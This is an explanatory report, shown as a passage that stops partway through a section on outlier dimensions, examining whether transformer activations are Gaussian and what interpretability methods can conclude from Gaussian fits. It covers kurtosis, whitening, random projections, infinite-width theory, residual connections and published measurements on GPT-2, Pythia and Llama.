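# Are Neural Network Activations Gaussian, and What Can Interpretability Methods Conclude from Treating Them So?

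## What does it mean to say that a layer's activations are Gaussian?

A neural network processes an input through a sequence of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers. In a language model, each layer computes a separate list for every token (a word or a piece of one). Researchers call this list, or vector, an activation. In this report, "activation" always means the whole vector, and each number in it is a coordinate. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, the activation passed between layers has 4,096 coordinates.

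When a network with fixed weights processes a large body of text, the activations at one layer form a cloud of points in a space of several thousand dimensions, called the layer's activation distribution. Many methods in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what trained networks compute, summarise this cloud by its average and spread and treat it as a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions. Some methods draw synthetic activations from the Gaussian and feed them to the network. Others flag activations that lie far from it, or use it to estimate how often the network will produce an output too rare to observe. The Gaussian is convenient because it is about the simplest distribution for thousands of correlated quantities, but it may not be accurate. Researchers who call activations Gaussian also do not all mean the same thing.

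### Mean, covariance and density

Most of the measurements concern transformers, the architecture of today's language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as a series of blocks that update one vector per token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. An engineer could therefore rotate the stream, and rotate every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. Nothing in this design makes any individual coordinate special, though training may still do so.

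An activation x is a vector with d coordinates, and the mean μ is the average activation vector. The covariance matrix Σ is a d-by-d table with the variance of each coordinate on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of coordinates off it. The covariance is positive when two coordinates tend to be above or below their averages together. *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD* (Feucht, 2026) estimates Σ from n activations by subtracting their mean from each, multiplying each centred vector by its own transpose, and averaging the resulting d-by-d matrices. At d = 4,096, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and the estimate has no inverse unless n exceeds d.

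Whitening is a linear change of coordinates after which every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates correlate. Feucht describes several ways to compute it, using either a Cholesky decomposition or the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix Σ. The results differ only by a rotation, and one standard choice multiplies the centred activation by Σ^(−1/2). Any cloud of activations with an invertible covariance matrix can be whitened, whatever its shape, and a cloud that wasn't Gaussian before whitening won't be Gaussian afterwards.

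The multivariate Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ has the density

p(x) = (2π)^(−d/2) · det(Σ)^(−1/2) · exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

The Gaussian assumption is strong because the density depends only on the mean μ and the covariance Σ. These two determine every other property of the distribution, including how often three coordinates are extreme together and what fraction of activations lie at least ten standard deviations from the mean along a given direction.

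A common first check on those further properties is kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of a variable's deviation from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. A Gaussian has kurtosis 3, and many papers subtract the 3 and report excess kurtosis. High values indicate heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are more frequent than in a Gaussian with the same variance. A variable with kurtosis of exactly 3 may still not be Gaussian because, as *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) acknowledges, excess kurtosis does not identify a distribution. For example, a variable that equals 0 with probability 2/3, and +√3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each, has kurtosis 3 but takes only three values.

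### Four claims that share a name

"The activations are Gaussian" can mean any of these:

- Pool every coordinate of every activation into one histogram, and the histogram is bell-shaped.
- Take the coordinates one at a time, and each is normal over inputs.
- Project the activations onto a randomly chosen direction, and for most directions the result is normal.
- The whole vector is jointly Gaussian, so that its projection onto every direction is normal.

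The density above describes joint normality, but much of the published evidence is for something weaker. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) uses histograms to show that hidden states entering the attention and MLP blocks (the two kinds of layer in a transformer) look Gaussian, while states inside the blocks look Laplacian, with a sharper peak and heavier tails. Histograms are enough for its purpose, which is to save computation by zeroing out small entries. *Expected Attention* (2025), which compresses a model's stored record of earlier tokens, relies more on the Gaussian shape. It describes the activations as approximately Gaussian because they have a single central peak, though it reports a few heavy-tailed outliers.

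A pooled histogram doesn't show whether the individual coordinates are normal. Suppose every coordinate is exactly normal with the same mean, but half have standard deviation 1 and half have 3. The pooled histogram then has kurtosis 4.9 and looks heavy-tailed. Now suppose a bell curve is cut into vertical slices of equal area, and each coordinate follows the curve within a single slice. The pooled histogram is then exactly normal even though none of the coordinates is close to normal.

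A vector whose coordinates are each normal need not be Gaussian either, even if the coordinates are uncorrelated. Rosenthal (2005) gives the standard counterexample in *A Rant About Uncorrelated Normal Random Variables*. Let X be standard normal, toss a fair coin, and set Y equal to X on heads and −X on tails. By symmetry, Y is also standard normal, and the covariance of X and Y is zero. But X + Y is 2X on heads and 0 on tails, so it equals zero half the time, which is impossible for a normal variable with positive variance.

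A plot of this pair shows two crossed diagonal lines. A Gaussian fitted to it has the identity as its covariance matrix, so it gives a round blob, nearly all of it off the lines. Rotating the picture by 45 degrees gives new coordinates proportional to X + Y and X − Y, exactly one of which is non-zero at a time. The same cloud therefore has normal coordinates in one set of axes and on-or-off coordinates in another. Researchers train sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild an activation from a few active directions out of a large dictionary, to find this on-or-off structure, which a residual stream with no preferred axes can contain even when its coordinates look normal.

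Projecting activations onto random directions is a weak test of whether they are Gaussian, because high-dimensional geometry makes most projections look normal anyway. *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets* (Klartag, 2025) gives the precise condition, which depends only on the lengths of the vectors after the data are whitened so that their root-mean-square length is √d. If nearly all vectors have length close to √d, all but a tiny fraction of directions give a nearly normal projection, but if the lengths vary widely, most directions do not. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) gives an older version by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman, which says that when many data vectors have nearly equal lengths and are nearly orthogonal, most one-dimensional projections look Gaussian regardless of the data's structure.

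Klartag's example is a simplex, d + 1 points all equally far from one another. With d = 4,096, the distribution consists of 4,097 isolated points, yet most of its projections are close to normal. Dasgupta, Hsu and Verma (2012), in *A Concentration Theorem for Projections*, print a random two-dimensional view of a 1,000-dimensional simplex next to a sample of 1,001 Gaussian points and ask the reader to guess which is which. The simplex is clearly non-Gaussian along specific directions, such as the line from the centre to one of the 4,097 points, where the projection is 64 standard deviations for that point and almost zero for all the others. Interpretability work is mostly about specific directions, such as one that tracks whether a statement is true, so normality along random directions is weak support for Gaussian assumptions in that work.

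### Distance from the mean, and the thin shell

The exponent in the Gaussian density contains the square of the Mahalanobis distance,

M(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

which is the ordinary distance from the mean after whitening. In one dimension it is the number of standard deviations from the average. In many dimensions it discounts the directions in which the cloud is wide, so that a modest step in a narrow direction can count for more than a long step in a wide one.

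If x is exactly Gaussian, its whitened coordinates are d independent standard normals, and M² is the sum of their squares. M² therefore has a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, whose mean is d and standard deviation is √(2d). For d = 4,096, M² has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of about 91, while M has a mean of about 64 and a standard deviation of about 0.7. Nearly every sample lies in a thin shell between distances 61 and 67.

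Samples lie far from the mean even though the density is highest there. *Willie Sutton and the multivariate normal distribution* (2011) explains this by volume. The amount of space at distance r from the mean grows like r to the power d − 1, which for thousands of dimensions outweighs the falling density until r gets close to √d. The average activation is therefore very untypical of the layer's activations.

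The average of M² is d for every distribution with an invertible covariance matrix, because whitening sets each of the d variances to 1. The shell's radius is therefore not evidence that activations are Gaussian, but the spread of M² around d can help distinguish a Gaussian from other distributions. For Rosenthal's pair, M² equals 2X², which has mean 2 and variance 8, whereas a two-dimensional Gaussian would give a variance of 4. For the simplex, M² always equals d, so its variance is zero. Even a chi-squared spread would not prove that the activations are Gaussian, since points can have the right distances and still cluster in a few directions.

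*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports how much the raw, unwhitened length of last-token activations varies on 5,918 question–answer pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, from the fourth layer onward, the standard deviation of the length is between 1.7% and 8.0% of its mean, depending on the layer. A whitened Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions would give 1.1%, a thinner shell, but the figures are not directly comparable because raw lengths include the mean and ignore the covariance. A large mean vector common to all activations would by itself make the raw lengths nearly equal, whatever the distribution around it.

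### Heavy tails, worked through

The simplest departure from a Gaussian is a scale that varies from one input to the next. An example of such a scale mixture is a variable drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 nine times in ten and 3 otherwise. Its variance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. A normal variable's fourth moment is three times its squared variance, so the mixture's fourth moment is 3 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 81) = 27. Its kurtosis, the fourth moment divided by the squared variance, is therefore 27/1.8² ≈ 8.3, compared with 3 for a Gaussian.

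Compare it with a Gaussian of the same variance, 1.8:

| Distance from the mean | Mixture beyond it | Gaussian beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 4.4% | 4.6% |
| 3 standard deviations | 1.8% | 0.27% |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.7% | 0.006% |

The two distributions give nearly the same probabilities at two standard deviations, but at four the Gaussian is wrong by a factor of more than a hundred. It is therefore adequate for finding where the middle 95% of values lie, but not for estimating the chance of a rare event.

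The mismatch is much worse for vectors. If we draw a 4,096-dimensional vector of independent standard normals and multiply the whole vector by 3 one time in ten, each coordinate has the distribution just described, and the covariance matrix is 1.8 times the identity. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then near 2,276 for the ordinary vectors and near 20,480 for the enlarged ones. The average is 4,096, but no vector is near it. A Gaussian with the correct mean and covariance produces samples centered on 4,096, with a standard deviation of 91. Synthetic activations from this fit would therefore practically never have the length of a real one, even though the bulk of each coordinate's histogram looks unremarkable.

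The example is less artificial than it may seem. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that almost all low-dimensional projections of a high-dimensional cloud of vectors look like a scale mixture of Gaussians. The mixture's scales follow the distribution of the vectors' lengths divided by the square root of the dimension. When the lengths are nearly constant, the mixture is close to a single Gaussian, which is the case Klartag's theorem covers. The main exception is data in well-separated clusters, because a typical projection keeps the clusters apart.

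### Which activations?

Whether a layer's activations are Gaussian depends on which activations are included, starting with the choice of inputs. For example, if the activations are Gaussian over English prose and Gaussian over Python code, but with different means, they are not Gaussian over the two together.

Token positions can matter even more. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured the residual stream at the first position of a prompt. In the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, this vector has length 593, around 14 times the typical length at later positions, and it was identical across eight different prompts. It does not change because the first token can attend only to itself, and Llama's tokeniser always puts the same start-of-text marker there. If one vector in a 256-token passage is 14 times as long as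 each of the other 255, it supplies 43% of the total squared length, so a covariance matrix that includes it largely describes that one fixed point. The large values do not depend on the marker. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that, in nearly all the models it examined, over 98% of vocabulary items trigger huge values when they come first, but rarely do so further along.

Whether activations look Gaussian also depends on the layer and on where within it they are recorded. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) measured the average length of residual-stream vectors at five layers in each of three models and found that it grew by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama. Pooling those layers would produce a scale mixture. In a GPT-2-style training run in *Sliding Networks* (2026), residual activations stayed approximately Gaussian, but the values entering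 the first block's nonlinearity were strongly non-Gaussian at an intermediate checkpoint. A claim of Gaussianity is therefore usable only if it specifies which activations it covers. *ICA Lens* (2026), for example, uses one million residual-stream vectors per model, taken after each block at random token positions in a named text collection, and analyses every layer separately.

### What a normality test can settle

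Once the set of activations is fixed, a significance test with enough data will reject the claim that they are Gaussian, however trivial the departure, because no real data is exactly Gaussian. The test returns a p-value, the probability of a departure at least as large as the observed one if the data were exactly Gaussian. *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World* (Lindsay and Liu, 2009) quotes the statistician Joseph Berkson, who argued in 1938 that fitting a normal curve to some 200,000 real observations of anything will give a tiny p-value, and interpretability researchers routinely collect a million activations.

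Lindsay and Liu use the blood pressure of 1,239 women as an example. Plotted against normal quantiles, the data follow a straight line except at the ends, and they expect many statisticians would be happy to use a normal model. But the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and theoretical cumulative curves, rejects normality with p = 0.0016. Lindsay and Liu therefore ask how many observations the test needs to reject normality half the time, which is 315 for these data. This number, the credibility index, does not depend on how much data was collected, and it shrinks as the departure from normality grows. *On approximate validation of models* (2019) develops related measures of approximate fit for the same reason.

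Lindsay and Liu note that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test responds more to the centre of a distribution than to its tails. The largest gap between the cumulative curves of the scale mixture above and the matching Gaussian is about 0.048, and it occurs only 0.8 standard deviations from the mean. At four standard deviations, the Gaussian understates the tail a hundredfold, but the gap is below 0.004. Rounding can also cause a rejection. A set of 2,603 heights passed the test when recorded to the millimetre and failed decisively when rounded to whole centimetres. Networks that run in 16-bit arithmetic round their activations as well. The standard tests also assume independent draws, but neighbouring tokens in a document are not independent.

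*RDQ* (Singh, 2026), a paper on storing model weights in fewer bits, reports that 27 of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B fail a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for Gaussianity. It gives no sample size, and it lists six layers as passing, which would leave 26 failures. The test takes a single list of numbers, but a layer produces vectors, and the paper does not specify whether the list pools all the coordinates or follows one of them. The paper may well be right that these layers are not exactly Gaussian. But the kurtosis along a few named directions, or the spread of M² around d, would be more useful than the number of failing layers for choosing an anomaly threshold or sampling synthetic activations.

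## Why would anyone expect activations to be Gaussian?

The usual reason is the central limit theorem. A sum of many independent random terms is close to normal, whatever distribution the terms have, as long as none of them dominates. Almost every number in a neural network is a weighted sum of hundreds or thousands of others, so the theorem seems to apply everywhere, but applying it requires specifying what is random. Theorists usually fix one input and imagine drawing the network's weights at random. Interpretability researchers study one trained network with fixed weights, so their randomness comes from the inputs. A coordinate can be exactly normal over random weights but far from normal over inputs.

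### Random weights and a fixed input

In a perceptron, the simplest kind of layered network, each unit computes

z = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ,

where the h's are the outputs of the n units in the previous layer, the w's are weights and b is a constant called the bias. The number z is the unit's pre-activation. The unit then applies a nonlinearity to it, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. Before training, engineers usually draw the weights independently with mean zero and a variance proportional to 1/n, which keeps z about the same size however wide the layer is.

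Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, trace the wide-network argument to Neal's work in 1994 on networks with one hidden layer. For a fixed input, the terms w₁h₁, w₂h₂ and so on are independent and identically distributed over random draws of the weights, so z becomes normal as n goes to infinity. The same reasoning works for several inputs at once. The values of z on any finite list of inputs become jointly Gaussian, which is the definition of a Gaussian process. Two units in the same layer also become independent, because they are jointly Gaussian with zero covariance. (Zero covariance alone would not be enough, as Rosenthal's pair shows.)

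For deeper networks, Lee and colleagues let the layers become infinitely wide one after another. Once the pre-activations in one layer are independent and identically distributed Gaussians, its outputs are also independent and identically distributed, so the central limit theorem applies to the next layer. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, proved convergence to a Gaussian process under broad conditions when all the layers grow wider together.

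For a single untrained network, this does imply that the coordinates of a wide layer's pre-activation vector on one input behave like independent draws from the same normal distribution, so their histogram is bell-shaped. But a given coordinate need not be normally distributed across inputs. Suppose the inputs to a ReLU network with no biases are copies of one photograph at different brightnesses. Doubling every pixel value doubles every pre-activation, so each coordinate is proportional to the brightness, whatever the network's width. If half the copies have one brightness and half have another, every coordinate takes just two values.

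The infinite-width limit also leaves out the learned internal representations that interpretability researchers want to study. Roberts and Yaida (2021) show in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* that the hidden layers of an infinitely wide network do not change during training, even though the network can fit data.

### Finite width makes the variance random

At finite width, Gaussian weights make the first layer exactly normal over weight draws, because the weights multiply fixed input values. In the second layer, they multiply the first layer's outputs, which are themselves random. Roberts and Yaida show that if the first layer's values are held fixed, z is normal with variance

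G = C_b + (C_w/n)(h₁² + … + hₙ²),

where C_b and C_w set the variances of the biases and weights. But G depends on the first layer's weights, so over all weight draws z is a scale mixture. The variance of G shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so wider layers bring the mixture closer to a single Gaussian.

The excess kurtosis of a scale mixture is three times the variance of G divided by the square of its mean. For a ReLU network without biases the calculation is short. If z is standard normal, the square of its ReLU output has mean 1/2 and variance 5/4, so the ratio for an average of n such squares is 5/n, and the second layer has excess kurtosis 15/n. Each later layer multiplies G by another independent random factor with the same relative variance. At layer L the excess kurtosis is therefore

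3[(1 + 5/n)^(L−1) − 1],

or about 15(L − 1)/n while that number is small.

| Width n | Layer 2 | Layer 32 | Layer 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 | 11 | 370 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.50 | 1.9 |
| 4,096 | 0.004 | 0.12 | 0.39 |

Roberts and Yaida find that the ratio of depth to width controls how far perceptrons in general depart from the Gaussian description. When the ratio is close to zero, the Gaussian description is accurate. When it is small but not negligible, the distribution is nearly Gaussian, with corrections that they can calculate. When it is much larger than 1, networks with different random weights behave so differently that no simple description works.

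*Convergence of neural networks to Gaussian mixture distribution* (2022) proves that widening only the last hidden layer gives a mixture of Gaussians centred on zero, and that widening the other layers brings this mixture closer to a single Gaussian. *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (2021) finds that width makes the output of these networks more Gaussian and depth makes its tails heavier. A Gaussian with a log-normally distributed scale fits the output very well, as one would expect if the variance is a product of many independent factors.

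Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and an untrained ReLU perceptron of that shape would have excess kurtosis of only 0.12. This is only a rough guide to transformers, but it suggests that finite width alone would not give an untrained model of that size heavy tails. If the trained model has heavy tails, training and the inputs are likelier causes.

### Can a narrow network be exactly Gaussian?

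Wolinski and Arbel (2025), in *Gaussian Pre-Activations in Neural Networks*, construct networks whose pre-activations should stay Gaussian at any width, assuming the pre-activations are independent. They start from the fact that a rescaled sum of independent, identically distributed terms is exactly Gaussian only if each term is Gaussian, so the product of a single weight and a single unit's output must itself be Gaussian.

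The usual choices of weight distribution and nonlinearity do not satisfy this condition. When two independent variables both have positive, continuous density at zero, their product has infinite density there, so a Gaussian weight times a tanh output has too sharp a peak to be Gaussian. Wolinski and Arbel conclude that the weights should have zero density at zero and lighter tails than a Gaussian. They draw the weights from a symmetric Weibull distribution, which has a hump on each side of zero, and compute a matching nonlinearity numerically. As one parameter varies, this nonlinearity changes from a tanh-like curve to a straight line. They acknowledge that the independence assumption strictly holds only at the second layer.

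To test ordinary networks and their own, they sent one image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, through 100-layer perceptrons. They drew the weights 10,000 times and applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the standardised pre-activations. With ReLU, the test rejected normality at widths of 10, 100 and 1,000. With tanh, it did so only at width 10. It did not reject normality for three of their own combinations, even at width 10. The ReLU result at width 1,000 is less surprising given the table above, where excess kurtosis reaches 1.9 by layer 100. Tanh probably does better because its outputs are bounded, which limits how far random changes in scale can build up.

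Here too, whether pre-activations pass as Gaussian depends on the sample size. Wolinski and Arbel's own construction failed a separate single-layer test with ten million draws when units had fewer than 30 inputs. Gaussian pre-activations also did not make networks better in general. ReLU and tanh gave better test accuracy than the new nonlinearities in small image classifiers, although the new ones usually trained faster in perceptrons only three units wide.

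Wolinski and Arbel also measured how similar the pre-activations of different images become, using 100 images and 1,000 draws of the weights. The average correlation between two images moved towards 1 with depth in every setting except ReLU at width 10. At a correlation of exactly 1, a pre-activation could be perfectly normal over weight draws but have the same value for every image in any one network.

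### Sums of features over inputs

When the weights are fixed, a Gaussian shape has to come from the data. The argument for expecting one treats an activation as a sum of features, which are directions the network adds when the input has some property, such as being in French. Projecting the activation onto any direction then gives a weighted sum of the features' strengths. If many features contribute similar amounts to this sum and depend only weakly on one another, it should be close to Gaussian.

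The rarer the features, the more of them must be added before their sum is close to Gaussian. A feature that is on 1% of the time and off otherwise has an excess kurtosis of about 95, compared with 0 for a Gaussian. Summing N independent features of this kind, all equal in size, divides the excess kurtosis by N, which gives 0.95 for 100 features and about 0.1 for 1,000.

The figure for 100 features makes the sum look closer to normal than it is. On average one of the 100 is on at a time, and for 37% of inputs none are, so the sum is exactly zero. With 1,000 features, the sum averages 10 and its histogram is roughly bell-shaped. It still exceeds its mean by more than four standard deviations about 0.027% of the time, nearly nine times as often as a Gaussian would. Much of this excess arises because the distribution is lopsided. Skewness, the standardised third moment, falls only in proportion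 to 1/√N, from 9.8 for one feature to 0.31 for 1,000.

The features also have to contribute similar amounts. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* gives a formula for this. Let u₁, …, u_d be independent variables with variance 1 and the same excess kurtosis γ, and form a weighted sum whose squared weights a₁², …, a_d² add up to 1. The excess kurtosis of the sum is then

γ(a₁⁴ + … + a_d⁴).

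The squared weight of a feature is its share of the variance. If one of the 1% features supplies half the variance, it adds 0.25 × 95, or about 24, to the excess kurtosis, however many small features supply the rest. Even a feature that supplies a tenth of the variance adds 0.95.

Dependence between features can undermine the argument just as much. Suppose a tenth of the inputs are code and the rest are prose, and each of 1,000 features is on 10% of the time in code and never in prose. Each feature is still on 1% of the time overall, but the sum is zero on all the prose and around 100 on the code. Its excess kurtosis is about 5.5, compared with about 0.1 if the features were independent. Real text has many topics, languages and formats that switch groups of features on together, so this is a serious objection.

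### Why random projections look normal anyway

Diaconis and Freedman's theorem, described earlier, gives another reason to expect bell curves over inputs, and it doesn't need independent features. Dümbgen and Zerial (2011) proved in *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* that the theorem's two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient for most projections to look like a scale mixture of Gaussians. Both conditions apply as the dimension d grows. The first is that the squared length of a random data vector, divided by d, settles to a fixed distribution, which is the distribution of the mixture's variances. The second is that the inner product of two independent data vectors, divided by d, goes to zero.

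One of their examples resembles a set of sparse features. Each of d coordinates is independently either zero or √d, and on average λ of them are non-zero. As d grows, a typical random projection approaches a mixture of Gaussians whose variance follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, so its excess kurtosis approaches 3/λ. With an average of ten features on at a time, the excess kurtosis is about 0.3, whether the full set has ten thousand features or ten million.

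The theorem also fills a gap in the wide-network argument. The weights into each unit of an untrained layer form a random direction, so the unit's pre-activation is a random projection of the previous layer's outputs. This projection should be close to normal across inputs if those outputs, after subtracting their mean, meet the theorem's two conditions and have nearly constant lengths. The photographs at different brightnesses do not meet the conditions because their vectors are all parallel. Training replaces the random directions with learned ones, which the theorem does not cover.

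Trying random directions is also a poor way to search for non-Gaussian structure. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* shows that when no direction has too much of the variance, the expected number of random directions needed to find one that is non-Gaussian by a fixed amount grows exponentially with the dimension.

### Mixing and residual connections

Architecture affects how evenly a network mixes its coordinates. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* compares ordinary transformers with versions that have no residual connections, where each block's output replaces its input instead of adding to it. The analysis uses the fourth-power formula above. Mixing d independent coordinates with equal weights of 1/√d reduces the excess kurtosis from γ to γ/d. A nonlinearity raises it again. Given Gaussian inputs, ReLU produces excess kurtosis of about 2.4,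 and GELU, a smoother alternative common in transformers, about 3.1. Mixing across 1,000 coordinates would reduce either to about 0.003.

A residual connection adds the old coordinate to the new sum without mixing it with other coordinates. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* derives the excess kurtosis of the result when the update has random weights. When d is large, it is approximately γ/(1 + m)², where γ is the old coordinate's excess kurtosis and m is the variance of the update relative to that of the old coordinate. If m is 0.5, 44% of the excess kurtosis remains, compared with 0.1% after even mixing across 1,000 coordinates. A heavy-tailed coordinate can therefore stay heavy-tailed for several layers.

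The paper concludes that residual connections preserve non-Gaussianity and can amplify it, but this formula supports only the claim about preservation. With random updates, the excess kurtosis still shrinks at every layer, only more slowly. It would grow only if the updates kept adding extreme values to the same coordinates. Trained updates may well do this, but the lemma cannot show it because it assumes random weights.

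Another of the paper's lemmas bounds how far one training step can move a weight matrix away from orthogonality, if the matrix starts out orthogonal (meaning that it preserves the lengths of vectors). For an optimiser that rescales the update as a whole matrix, the bound is proportional to the step size η. For an optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient entry, a simplified stand-in for AdamW, the bound grows like η√d + η²d, where √d is 64 at d = 4,096. The paper therefore predicts near-Gaussian activations only for networks that have no residual connections, start with orthogonal weights and use a whole-matrix optimiser.

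Its experiments support this. The authors trained 24-layer language models for 50,000 steps on web text. In residual models trained with AdamW, excess kurtosis rose quickly and kept rising throughout training. Training residual models with KL Shampoo, a whole-matrix optimiser, slowed the rise, but the values remained high. In residual-free models trained with KL Shampoo, excess kurtosis stayed close to zero and was 0.259 in layer 16 at the end of training. This is still far above what the lemmas predict, since mixing the coordinates evenly after a GELU would give less than 0.03 for any width above about 100, so presumably the coordinates are not independent or the mixing is not even. The residual-free models were slightly less accurate, averaging 43.5% on eight benchmarks, compared with 45.2% for residual models trained with the same optimiser.

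Even perfect mixing would not make the whole activation distribution Gaussian, because an orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects the cloud of activations. If the original coordinates had an excess kurtosis of 95, the new ones might have 0.02, but projecting onto the original directions would give 95 again.

### Do many features contribute to each neuron?

Two findings are relevant to whether many features make comparable contributions. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of the neurons (single units inside an MLP block) in one open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative values separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

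We can only infer what this means for Gaussianity. If a neuron has one main job, a single feature may supply much of the variance of its pre-activation, and the central limit argument would then fail for that neuron. The argument could still hold for a coordinate of the residual stream, which adds up the outputs of thousands of neurons. This would fit the histograms described earlier, which look Gaussian for states entering the blocks and Laplacian inside them. But a neuron's pre-activation is a projection of the normalised residual stream onto a learned direction, so the stream could have nearly Gaussian coordinates and still be far from Gaussian along many of the directions the model uses.

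Alternatively, a neuron's pre-activation could follow a bell curve, with only the top 1% of values corresponding to the concept the neuron represents and the nonlinearity removing most of the rest. The neuron would then seem to respond to a single concept even though many features contribute to its pre-activation. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires measuring the distribution along the learned directions.

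## What do activations look like one coordinate at a time?

Most published measurements of activation shape do not follow one coordinate across inputs. Suppose we record a layer's activations in a table with one row per token and one column per coordinate. We can then compute kurtosis in three ways:

- Pooled kurtosis uses every entry in the table.
- Within-token kurtosis uses the entries of one row, and researchers usually average it over many rows.
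- Per-coordinate kurtosis uses the entries of one column, so it describes how one coordinate varies over inputs.

Per-coordinate kurtosis can differ enormously from pooled and within-token kurtosis. For example, suppose 4,096 independent coordinates are each normal over inputs with variance 1, and one has a mean of 50 while the rest have a mean of 0. Their joint distribution is exactly Gaussian, and each coordinate has a kurtosis of 3. But the pooled and within-token kurtosis are both about 590, because one entry in every row is far larger than the others. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses a vector like this as a simplified model of an activation with one outlier dimension.

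In a Gaussian fitted to this layer, the 50 would be part of the mean vector and would not make the fit worse. A kurtosis in the hundreds is therefore not always evidence against a Gaussian fit. Per-coordinate kurtosis is more relevant to methods that fit a Gaussian, but researchers report it less often.

### Pooled histograms of GPT-2 and Pythia

A January 2023 survey of GPT-2 models plotted histograms of residual-stream values, pooled over the tokens of a sequence. It described the values after the attention blocks of layers 0 and 10 in GPT-2-medium as "nearly Gaussian", with a few extreme outliers. The outliers stayed in the same coordinates across tokens and blocks, and setting them to zero substantially changed the model's loss.

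Some readers disputed the description. One found that exponential curves fitted some of the published histograms well and Gaussians did not, even with the outliers excluded. Another had found in earlier work that a logistic distribution, bell-shaped with exponential tails, was probably a better model. Logistic and Gaussian distributions are hard to tell apart on an ordinary plot, but on a logarithmic vertical axis exponential tails are straight, while Gaussian tails curve downwards. A logistic variable has kurtosis 4.2 and lies more than four standard deviations from its mean 0.14% of the time, about 22 times as often as a Gaussian.

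A 2024 follow-up fitted a range of distributions to residual-stream values from three GPT-2 models and three from Pythia, another open model family. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the input sentences, 200 for each combination of ten subjects and twelve attributes, such as tone or language. For each layer and combination, the analysis pooled the values from all coordinates into one list.

In Pythia, the logistic distribution and its close relatives fitted best in 85% of cases. In GPT-2, a t-distribution with few degrees of freedom fitted best in 37% of cases, and logistic-type distributions did in about two-thirds of the rest. The tails of a t-distribution shrink only as a power of the distance from the centre, and its kurtosis is infinite with four or fewer degrees of freedom. Activations in the final layer of Pythia-160m had two symmetrical peaks. Elsewhere, the distributions often had small peaks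 on both sides of the main one, most distinctly for Japanese sentences. The follow-up did not find the isolated outliers that the 2023 survey reported, even in GPT-2.

Pooling could have produced much of this. Normal coordinates with unequal variances give a heavy-tailed histogram when pooled, as in the earlier example, and that histogram can follow exactly a logistic or a t-distribution. The coordinates' variances would need a standard deviation of about 63% of their average to match the kurtosis of a logistic distribution, which seems quite plausible.

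Differences between the coordinates' means can produce the secondary peaks. In GPT-2-small, which has 768 coordinates, one coordinate with a mean far from the others would add a bump containing 0.13% of the histogram's area. The follow-up is therefore good evidence about pooled values, but it does not show that individual coordinates are logistic. "Best fit" means only that a distribution fit better than the other candidates.

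### The covariance spectrum

The 2023 survey also estimated the covariance matrix of GPT-2-small's residual stream from about 10,000 random text sequences. The matrix's eigenvalues, which are the variances along its principal directions, approximately followed a power law when sorted from largest to smallest, until a sharp drop at the end. The survey found a similar power law in the covariances between tokens in the text, and suggested that the network mimics the structure of its training data.

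A Gaussian can have any covariance matrix, so a power-law spectrum is not evidence for or against a Gaussian shape. The spectrum does affect how much the lengths of activations vary. Suppose the variance along the k-th direction is proportional to 1/k, with 768 directions. The top ten directions then hold 41% of the variance. Even if the activations are exactly Gaussian, their squared distance from the mean has a standard deviation equal to 25% of its average, compared with 5% if all the variances are equal. Widely varying raw lengths are therefore weak evidence of a scale mixture, and researchers should whiten the activations before comparing lengths.

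### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied outlier dimensions in a 200-million-parameter model at Anthropic. They were following up Tim Dettmers's finding that some residual-stream coordinates have values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate's. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value exceeded 6 even once in a batch of 131,072 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outliers among its 1,280 coordinates by this loose criterion.

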